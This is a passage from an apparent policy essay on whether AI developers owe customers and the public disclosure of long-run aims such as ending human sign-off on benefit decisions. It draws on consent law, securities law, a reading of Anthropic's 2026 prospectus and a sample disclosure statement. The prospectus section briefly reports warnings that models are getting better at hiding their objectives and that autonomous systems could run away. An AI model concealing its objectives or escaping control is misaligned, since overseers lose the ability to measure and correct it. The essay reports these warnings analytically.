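A survey can measure whether people accept a project and trust the company behind it, but it can't directly measure whether their consent is valid, which depends on what they knew and whether they were free to refuse. Disclosure can reduce acceptance while making consent more valid. In the example of the 100 residents, support for letting agents sort claims fell from 85 to 60 when the developer revealed its plan to end the sign-off, but the 60 who remained had agreed to something much closer to what the developer intended to do.

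A well-liked developer that wins a contract by hiding its plans has acceptance and trust, but not valid consent. Officials can also accept software from a developer they don't trust at all, after it has disclosed everything, because the software is good and the department can easily leave. Trust is useful only if the developer deserves it. If a developer plans to take over a department's decisions, an official is better off if disclosure of that plan lowers her trust.

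Some people would lose if disclosure led to a refusal, since accurate agents would have paid them sooner. A developer who accepts the points above might still argue that a refusal would leave everyone worse off. But expecting a refusal is evidence that the information matters, as it was against the obstetrician in *Montgomery*.

The polls weaken the excuse further. By analogy with the second part of the *Montgomery* test, a developer can hardly say it did not know that residents cared about the sign-off when fewer than one in ten Americans would let AI make such decisions alone. But a fact is not material just because it is unpopular. If people would reject a supplier because of its founder's religion, the supplier has no duty to volunteer that information under Luban's version of the publicity principle, because the objection has no morally justifiable basis.

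### When silence pays

Suppose a developer cares only about keeping public support. Let *S* be the share of people who support the project without knowing its long-run aims, and *D* the share who support it if they hear about the aims at the start. Let *R* be the share who support it if they hear about them later, and *q* the probability that the aims come out. Staying silent gives the developer average support of (1 − *q*)*S* + *qR*, so candour does better if:

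*q* > (*S* − *D*) ÷ (*S* − *R*)

With the residents' figures, *S* is 85 and *D* is 60. If feeling deceived reduces late support, *R*, to 45, candour does better once the chance of exposure exceeds 25 ÷ 40, or 62.5%. If *R* falls to 35, the threshold is 50%. But if people who learn late are no angrier than people who learned early, *R* is also 60 and the threshold is 100%, so silence does at least as well as candour even when exposure is certain.

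The claim that silence backfires therefore depends on the difference between *D* and *R*, which nobody has measured for long-run aims. The Alameda case can't be used to estimate it, because the council closed the cloud-brightening trial before learning about the larger test.

This calculation also overstates how well public anger will keep companies honest, because it counts support as valuable whenever it comes. A department that learns the truth after its experienced caseworkers have left may be furious and still renew the contract, so a developer loses least by staying silent when people can no longer act on what they learn.

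### The missing experiment

Researchers could measure all three shares with a two-stage survey experiment. Participants would read a fictional developer's realistic application for agents that sort benefit claims. A random half would also read a page on the developer's aims, including its plan to end the sign-off in the second year and its leaders' hope that AI will eventually run public administration. Everyone would then say whether they support the contract, how much they trust the developer and what they think they are agreeing to. These answers would give *S* and *D*.

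Some weeks later, the researchers would show the same page to the people who had not seen it. The others would reread it, so that both groups had the aims fresh in their minds, and everyone would answer the questions again. Comparing the two groups' answers would show whether learning of the aims late does extra damage.

The experiment needs to be large, because the extra damage may be small. Suppose researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 60% support to 55%, using the usual 5% significance level. The number of people in each group is about:

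7.84 × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.55 × 0.45) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,530

They would need to recruit more than that at the start, since some people will not return for the second stage.

Adding groups would make the results more useful. One group could read only about the plan for the sign-off and another only about the leaders' hope, to test whether people treat an adopted goal differently from a private opinion. A third could first read a promise that AI will always support staff, which Batteux's results suggest would make the later news more damaging. Some participants could learn of the aims from the developer and others from a journalist. Another version of the application could give the department a right to leave and the money to retain 300 caseworkers. If support recovered in that group, developers would have a practical reason to offer such terms when they disclose their aims.

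The researchers should also check that a single page can change anyone's mind. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) has a good way to do this. Its participants read packets of articles that described AI in more or less human terms, and an additional group read alarming articles about large-scale risks. If even the alarming articles had no effect, that would show that the method could not detect a change.

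Such an experiment would still have limits. People answering a survey lose nothing if they misjudge the contract, and a fictional company has no reputation to protect. Residents may also react differently from officials, who have budgets to meet and can bargain over terms. Researchers could run a smaller version with people who buy software for public agencies, asking them, after they read about the developer's aims, whether they would sign and which clauses they would add.

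## What the law requires now, and what a statement of long-run aims could contain

The AI transparency laws require developers to explain how they would prevent a catastrophe, but not to disclose what they hope to achieve. An official who wants to know what her supplier is working towards can already ask on her own application form.

### What the AI laws cover

California passed its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in 2025, and New York and Illinois followed with similar laws. The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that make general-purpose AI. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025.

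| Rule | Who must comply | Main requirements | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, with most duties only for those earning over $500 million a year | A published safety framework, a report with each new model, and incident reports within 15 days | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers earning over $500 million a year | Registration, a published safety framework, and incident reports within 72 hours | January 2027 |
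| Illinois's SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Duties similar to California's, plus annual independent audits from 2028 | January 2027 |
| EU code of practice | Companies that sign it, with the safety chapter covering only the most powerful models | A risk framework and model reports for the EU's AI Office, and reports of serious incidents | The AI Act's duties began in August 2025, and fines became possible in August 2026 |

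New York has opened registration and can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require annual independent audits.

None of these rules requires a developer to state its long-run aims. Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk has to involve a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. Replacing a benefits office's caseworkers with AI agents over four years would not qualify. The act does cover a model that evades its developer's control, but not a deliberate handover of work to agents. If agents gradually came to run most public offices with proper authorization, a developer could comply with SB 53 throughout without disclosing that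 it had always intended this.

The EU code comes closer. Companies that sign its safety chapter must estimate when they will have a model in a higher risk tier than any they have built so far, and can give the estimate as a range or as probabilities. So a regulator can ask for forecasts without demanding false precision. But these forecasts are about what models will be able to do, and they go to the AI Office. Companies publish summaries only where that helps to deal with the risks.

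The laws also apply to the makers of the largest models, so a firm that builds benefits agents on another company's model may have no duties under them.

### How securities law handles uncertain events

Companies that sell shares have had to disclose uncertain events for much longer. In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the US Supreme Court held that an omitted fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important when deciding how to vote. This test resembles the first part of *Montgomery*'s. The Court rejected a lower court's test, which asked only whether a shareholder *might* consider the fact important, because it thought that test would frighten managers into disclosing everything they knew and so "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information".

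*Basic v. Levinson* (1988) applied the test to something that might never happen. Basic Incorporated publicly denied three times that it was in merger talks, although it was talking to Combustion Engineering. Some shareholders sold before the companies announced the merger in December 1978 and missed the higher price. Basic argued that talks were not material until the two sides had agreed on a price and a structure. The court disagreed and held that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on balancing how probable it is against how large its effect would be.

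The simplest way to do this is to multiply the two:

- A 1% chance of losing everything: 1% × 100% = 1.0% of the investment's value
- A 50% chance of losing 1%: 50% × 1% = 0.5% of its value

The unlikely disaster therefore matters twice as much as the likely nuisance, and a company that disclosed only the nuisance would leave out the more important fact. However, the court did not tell anyone to multiply, and it set no cut-off.

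Multiplying probability by magnitude works for shareholders because they cannot lose more than they invested. If the cut-off were 0.5% of that value, no event with a probability below 1 in 200 could be material. The public's losses have no such limit. If 10<sup>16</sup> people might live in the future, a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing all those lives has an expected loss of 10,000 lives, so a developer would have to disclose it. The developer would also have to disclose a one-in-a-trillion chance that *refusing* its software would lead to the same disaster by another route. Every remote possibility of a disaster on this scale would be material, and the official would be buried in alarming but trivial disclosures.

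A minimum probability would prevent this. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share sales, already uses one for some purposes. Companies must discuss known trends that are reasonably likely to have a material effect. The plan to end the caseworker's sign-off would easily meet the minimum. If the plan has an 80% chance of going ahead and would eliminate 200 caseworker jobs, the expected loss is 160 jobs, and calculating it doesn't require an estimate of how many people will ever live.

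The test also leaves out what the reader can do about a risk. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Dario Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. For an investor, that is an expected loss of 10% to 25% of the investment's value, far more than for most risks that companies disclose. Yet investors quoted in Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026) were more concerned about security failures and flawed software updates, because nobody can hedge against the end of civilisation. Selling the shares would not help, since whatever the investor bought instead would be lost too. A legislature can delay or forbid a technology, so information about the same risk can be vital to a legislator even if it is nearly useless to a shareholder.

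Securities law also treats half-truths much more harshly than silence. Basic was sued because it denied the talks, and the court noted that silence is not misleading unless there is a duty to disclose. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court confirmed that investors cannot use the SEC's main anti-fraud rule to sue over a pure omission. A company that registers shares for public sale has a duty to disclose and can be liable for omitting required facts. That duty does not apply when a developer sells software to a benefits office.

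### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic took on that duty in October 2026, when it filed the prospectus for its stock-market listing. The listing raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) puts the company's value at about $1.5 trillion. Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the shares for individual investors, according to Revell's *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (2026).

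Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's legal purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Ortutay (2026) quotes a more revealing statement from Anthropic, that it strives to bring humanity safely into an era in which transformative AI has "tremendous and potentially decisive influence over a broad range of human undertakings".

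This sentence combines Anthropic's goal of a safe arrival with its forecast that AI will have decisive influence when we get there. It leaves open who will direct that influence, which is what a legislator worried about handover would most want to know.

Anthropic's prospectus expresses large hopes for AI. On its website for the listing, the company quotes its founders' belief that AI, if managed well, could bring cures for major diseases within reach. In a video reported by Inquisitr, Amodei told investors that "we can create an age of miracles". *Anthropic’s IPO Prospectus Is a Fucking Doozy* (Gruber, 2026) quotes a Reuters story on an earlier draft. The story described a bet that AI will transform the economy more than industrialisation, electricity and the internet did. In a critique for *MIT Technology Review*, published in Chinese by 观察者网 as *Anthropic，以“救世主”为名粉饰万亿野心* (2026), Will Douglas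 Heaven noted that Anthropic invited investors to see their purchase as a way of joining a greater cause. He also noted that it treated the possibility that its models have something like inner experience as a business risk. Shareholders have therefore received a warning about digital minds that few public agencies will have read.

The filing's most useful passages on superintelligence describe how Anthropic expects to build its next models. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the whole document, identifies the core business plan as "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. This is an adopted goal, and it will affect every customer. Anthropic's models already write "a large and growing share of our code", in words Nolan quotes, and do more and more of its research, including safety research.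 *Anthropic's IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026) quotes warnings that a flaw in one model could spread to its successors and that the company may not notice a significant acceleration "until after it has occurred".

Risks take up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's prospectus. In *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (2026), Mills puts Anthropic's risk section at 69,800 words and Meta's at 15,600. Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that people inside the company share this concern. It also warned that its models are getting better at hiding their objectives, which may make it harder to measure how well aligned they are. No single insurer could cover the worst outcomes, and the whole insurance industry might not be able to either.

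Mowshowitz nevertheless thinks the prospectus plays the danger down, because it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. The wording reported in Ortutay (2026), *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, supports him. Anthropic wrote that the risk is greatest if systems are "allowed to operate with a high degree of autonomy", without saying who would allow it. Anthropic is one of the few companies that could. The prospectus would have been more informative if it had described how much autonomy the company itself would accept.

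The prospectus is more informative about who makes such decisions. A trust with no financial stake in Anthropic elects most of the board. The seven co-founders control 50.1% of the votes on other matters, and Mowshowitz finds that they and the employees together can overrule the trust. Anyone deciding whose private opinions matter at the company could start with the co-founders.

### What the public hears instead

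When California announced its agreement with Anthropic, it assured public employees that AI would support their work and not replace it. Chakravorti, who reviewed Anthropic's prospectus in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (2026), says the company acknowledges there that human oversight can fail under pressure to raise productivity. State officials may have known more than they published, but an employee who read only the announcement would have learned less about this problem than a potential investor who read the prospectus.

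Anthropic told investors that local opposition to data centres over land, water and power could harm its business. Residents at a planning meeting hear about these issues too, but the planning application need not mention that the company that owns the AI models hopes they will soon build their own successors.

An official could read the public prospectus, but its 240,000 words would take her 16 hours at 250 words a minute. She still might not find what she needs, because the prospectus describes dangers mainly as possible costs to Anthropic. Chakravorti counts one passing mention of overreliance on AI and none of deskilling, in which people lose abilities they no longer practise. Deskilling would take away the benefits office's power to refuse its supplier's next step, but it would show up in Anthropic's accounts only if customers complained, sued or left.

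Chakravorti proposes that Anthropic publish a second document, a "Public Risk Statement". Among other things, it would identify the people who supervise the AI and explain whether they have enough time, information and power to reject its decisions. The statement could build on an existing legal duty. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which means it must balance profit against a stated public purpose, and it already has to report periodically on how it has served the people its conduct affects. Chakravorti complains that these reports describe effort more than results.

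A year before the listing, Strauss and O'Reilly (2025), in *AI Isn’t a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure*, argued that corporate filings should cover the risks that come from competition for profit, not the story of runaway superintelligence. They proposed making large private AI companies meet public disclosure standards, defining which AI incidents are material, adding those incidents to the reports listed companies already file, and prosecuting firms that exaggerate. These reforms are sensible, and a department would benefit from knowing about its supplier's outages and debts. But the reforms would define materiality by what investors care about, and investors would have no reason to object if a supplier kept every customer while those customers lost their caseworkers.

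### Objections to a legal duty

If a US state went further and required every AI supplier to disclose its long-run aims, a supplier could object that the law compelled it to speak. Courts allow governments to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about a product or service, a standard set in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a case about a lawyer's advertisements. They are much more suspicious of requirements to express opinions. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech, because this forced them to take positions on controversial subjects. A law that required a chief executive to write about whether machines should govern would risk being blocked for the same reason.

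The best reply is to ask only applicants, and to ask them for facts, such as whether the board has approved a plan to end the sign-off, and for when. A department choosing a supplier also has more freedom to ask questions than a legislature regulating everybody, but that freedom has limits. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court held that Congress could not make groups adopt a policy opposing prostitution in return for money to fight AIDS. Similarly, a department can ask what the supplier plans to do with its claims, but it should not demand a declaration that humans must always be in charge.

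Lawyers may also turn any required statement into boilerplate. The SEC has fought this for years and now requires a summary of no more than two pages when a company's discussion of risk exceeds fifteen, yet Anthropic's still ran to 93. A statement of aims could become just as uninformative, with every supplier writing that its products "may evolve". A one-page limit would help, and so would questions that require a date, a number or a name. Courts have also found that a company can mislead investors by describing something as only a risk when it has already happened, as a federal appeals court did in a 2021 case about a security flaw at Google. A department could apply that principle to plans by making it a breach of contract for a supplier to write "may" about a change it has already scheduled.

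A duty to disclose long-run goals would put candid companies at greater risk than evasive ones. According to Chakravorti, Anthropic warned investors that its statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". Speaking plainly to a government customer can also hurt a company. When Anthropic refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon designated it a security risk. Nolan reports that one court found the government's conduct retaliatory but another upheld the designation.

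This objection is stronger against voluntary disclosure than against a mandatory rule. If only one bidder describes its plans, it may lose to a competitor with the same plans and a shorter application. If every bidder must answer the same questions and sign the answers, none can gain an advantage by staying silent. The state could also protect sincere forecasts. American law already shields many forward-looking statements by listed companies if they come with meaningful warnings, although not those in an initial public offering. A supplier would then face penalties for hiding a plan, but not for a prediction that failed. It might still lose the contract because the official dislikes its plan, and a fair process should not protect it from that.

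Beliefs about AI change quickly, and a company might now disown the aims it wrote down in 2023. A duty to disclose might therefore tempt leaders to avoid forming plans or to keep them out of writing. But securities law handles changeable beliefs tolerably well. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a prospectus is not a false statement just because it proves wrong, though it can mislead if the company omits important facts about its basis. A statement of aims should likewise carry a date and have to be true on that date. The supplier may change its mind the next month, as long as it tells the department. The temptation to keep plans unwritten is harder to remove, but a company can't easily hire a team and build a product without recording why.

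### A one-page statement

Pellwood Systems, a hypothetical company, wants to sell agents to the benefits office with 400 caseworkers. Its statement has three layers: an opening paragraph that residents can read in under a minute, a table that officials can use to write the contract, and the records that support both, which an adviser appointed by the department can check.

> **Pellwood Systems: statement of long-run aims, 1 March 2027**
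>
> Pellwood is asking permission for its agents to sort benefit claims. It also plans for them to decide routine claims without a caseworker's approval, probably in the second year, and later to draft the department's budget. The department can refuse either step and keep the sorting service at the same price.

| Subject | Pellwood's statement |
|---|---|
| Adopted goals | End the sign-off on routine claims 18 to 30 months after launch. Sell budget-drafting agents within five years. Build agents that can do most office work. |
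| Outcomes it rules out | Agents deciding appeals. Using the department's records to train agents for decisions that the department has not approved. |
| Outcomes it would accept, and on whose authority | A fall from 400 caseworkers to about 160, if the legislature approves it. AI making most of the state's administrative decisions, if the legislature votes for this and pays for enough trained staff to reverse it. |
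| Leaders' known dissent | The founder, who controls 55% of the votes, hopes that AI will one day run public administration. The board has not adopted this aim. Two of its seven directors oppose ending the sign-off. |
| Confidence | 80% that the agents will be ready to decide routine claims within 30 months. 40% that budget agents will be on sale within five years. No estimate of when AI might run public administration, because Pellwood has no method it trusts. |
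| Triggers for revision | The agents make fewer errors than caseworkers for six months. The office has fewer than 320 trained caseworkers. The board adopts or drops a goal. Control of the company changes. Pellwood will issue a new statement within 30 days of any of these, and every year in any case. |

> The department's adviser may inspect the board minutes, budgets and staffing forecasts that this page relies on. The chief executive signs the page on the board's behalf.

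The table includes the founder's private hope because the founder can turn it into policy. It would leave out the same hope if an engineer held it. Pellwood also admits that it can't estimate when AI might run public administration, which is more useful than inventing a percentage.

Pellwood's commitment to rule out certain outcomes is enforceable only if it is in the contract. Otherwise, a new owner could drop it immediately after buying the company, so the department should copy the row listing those outcomes into the contract and make a breach grounds for ending it.

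With 15% of its caseworkers leaving each year, the office reaches the staffing trigger of 320 after about 16 months, five months before it drops below the 300 it needs to take the work back. If Pellwood uses its full 30 days, the department gets only four months' warning. That is too late if it takes a year to train a caseworker. In that case the trigger should be about 353, because losing 15% of 353 caseworkers over a year leaves about 300.

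### How each position would amend it

People who think the public is owed a full account would move the founder's hope into the opening paragraph, since most residents will read nothing else. They would also want Pellwood to add its leaders' beliefs about superintelligence and digital minds, even without percentages, and to read the statement aloud at the hearing so that everyone knows the others have heard it. They would let Pellwood withhold trade secrets from the published records, but not a plan that residents might legitimately oppose.

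Supporters of staged communication would shorten the table, perhaps by replacing the rows on budget agents and the founder's hope with one sentence: "Pellwood has longer-term aims for public administration, which it will describe before it offers any product beyond claims, and will discuss now if asked." That keeps the schedule public and ties the fuller description to a specific event. They could not postpone disclosing the plan to end the sign-off. The office starts losing experienced staff soon after launch, so the department has to hear about that plan before it signs.

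People who think disclosure is not enough would revise the row on authority most. They would doubt that one state's legislature can authorise a company to build agents that do most office work everywhere, since this would affect people in other states and countries. Their version would limit the department's approval to sorting claims and add, "Nothing in this statement gives Pellwood permission to pursue its wider goals." It would also suspend the plan to end the sign-off until a citizens' assembly had considered it and the legislature had voted. Until then, claimants could insist on a human decision.

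Someone who expects competition, governments and the systems themselves to determine the long-run outcome would replace the founder's hope and most of the confidence estimates with things the department can measure, such as how often caseworkers overrule the agents, how many claims each caseworker approves in an hour, and what it would cost to move the records to another supplier. They would also add triggers that Pellwood does not control, including a competitor's release of agents that work without a sign-off, or a change in the underlying model's behaviour. Whatever Pellwood's board intended, the sign-off has effectively ended a year early if caseworkers are approving a claim every ten seconds by the sixth month.
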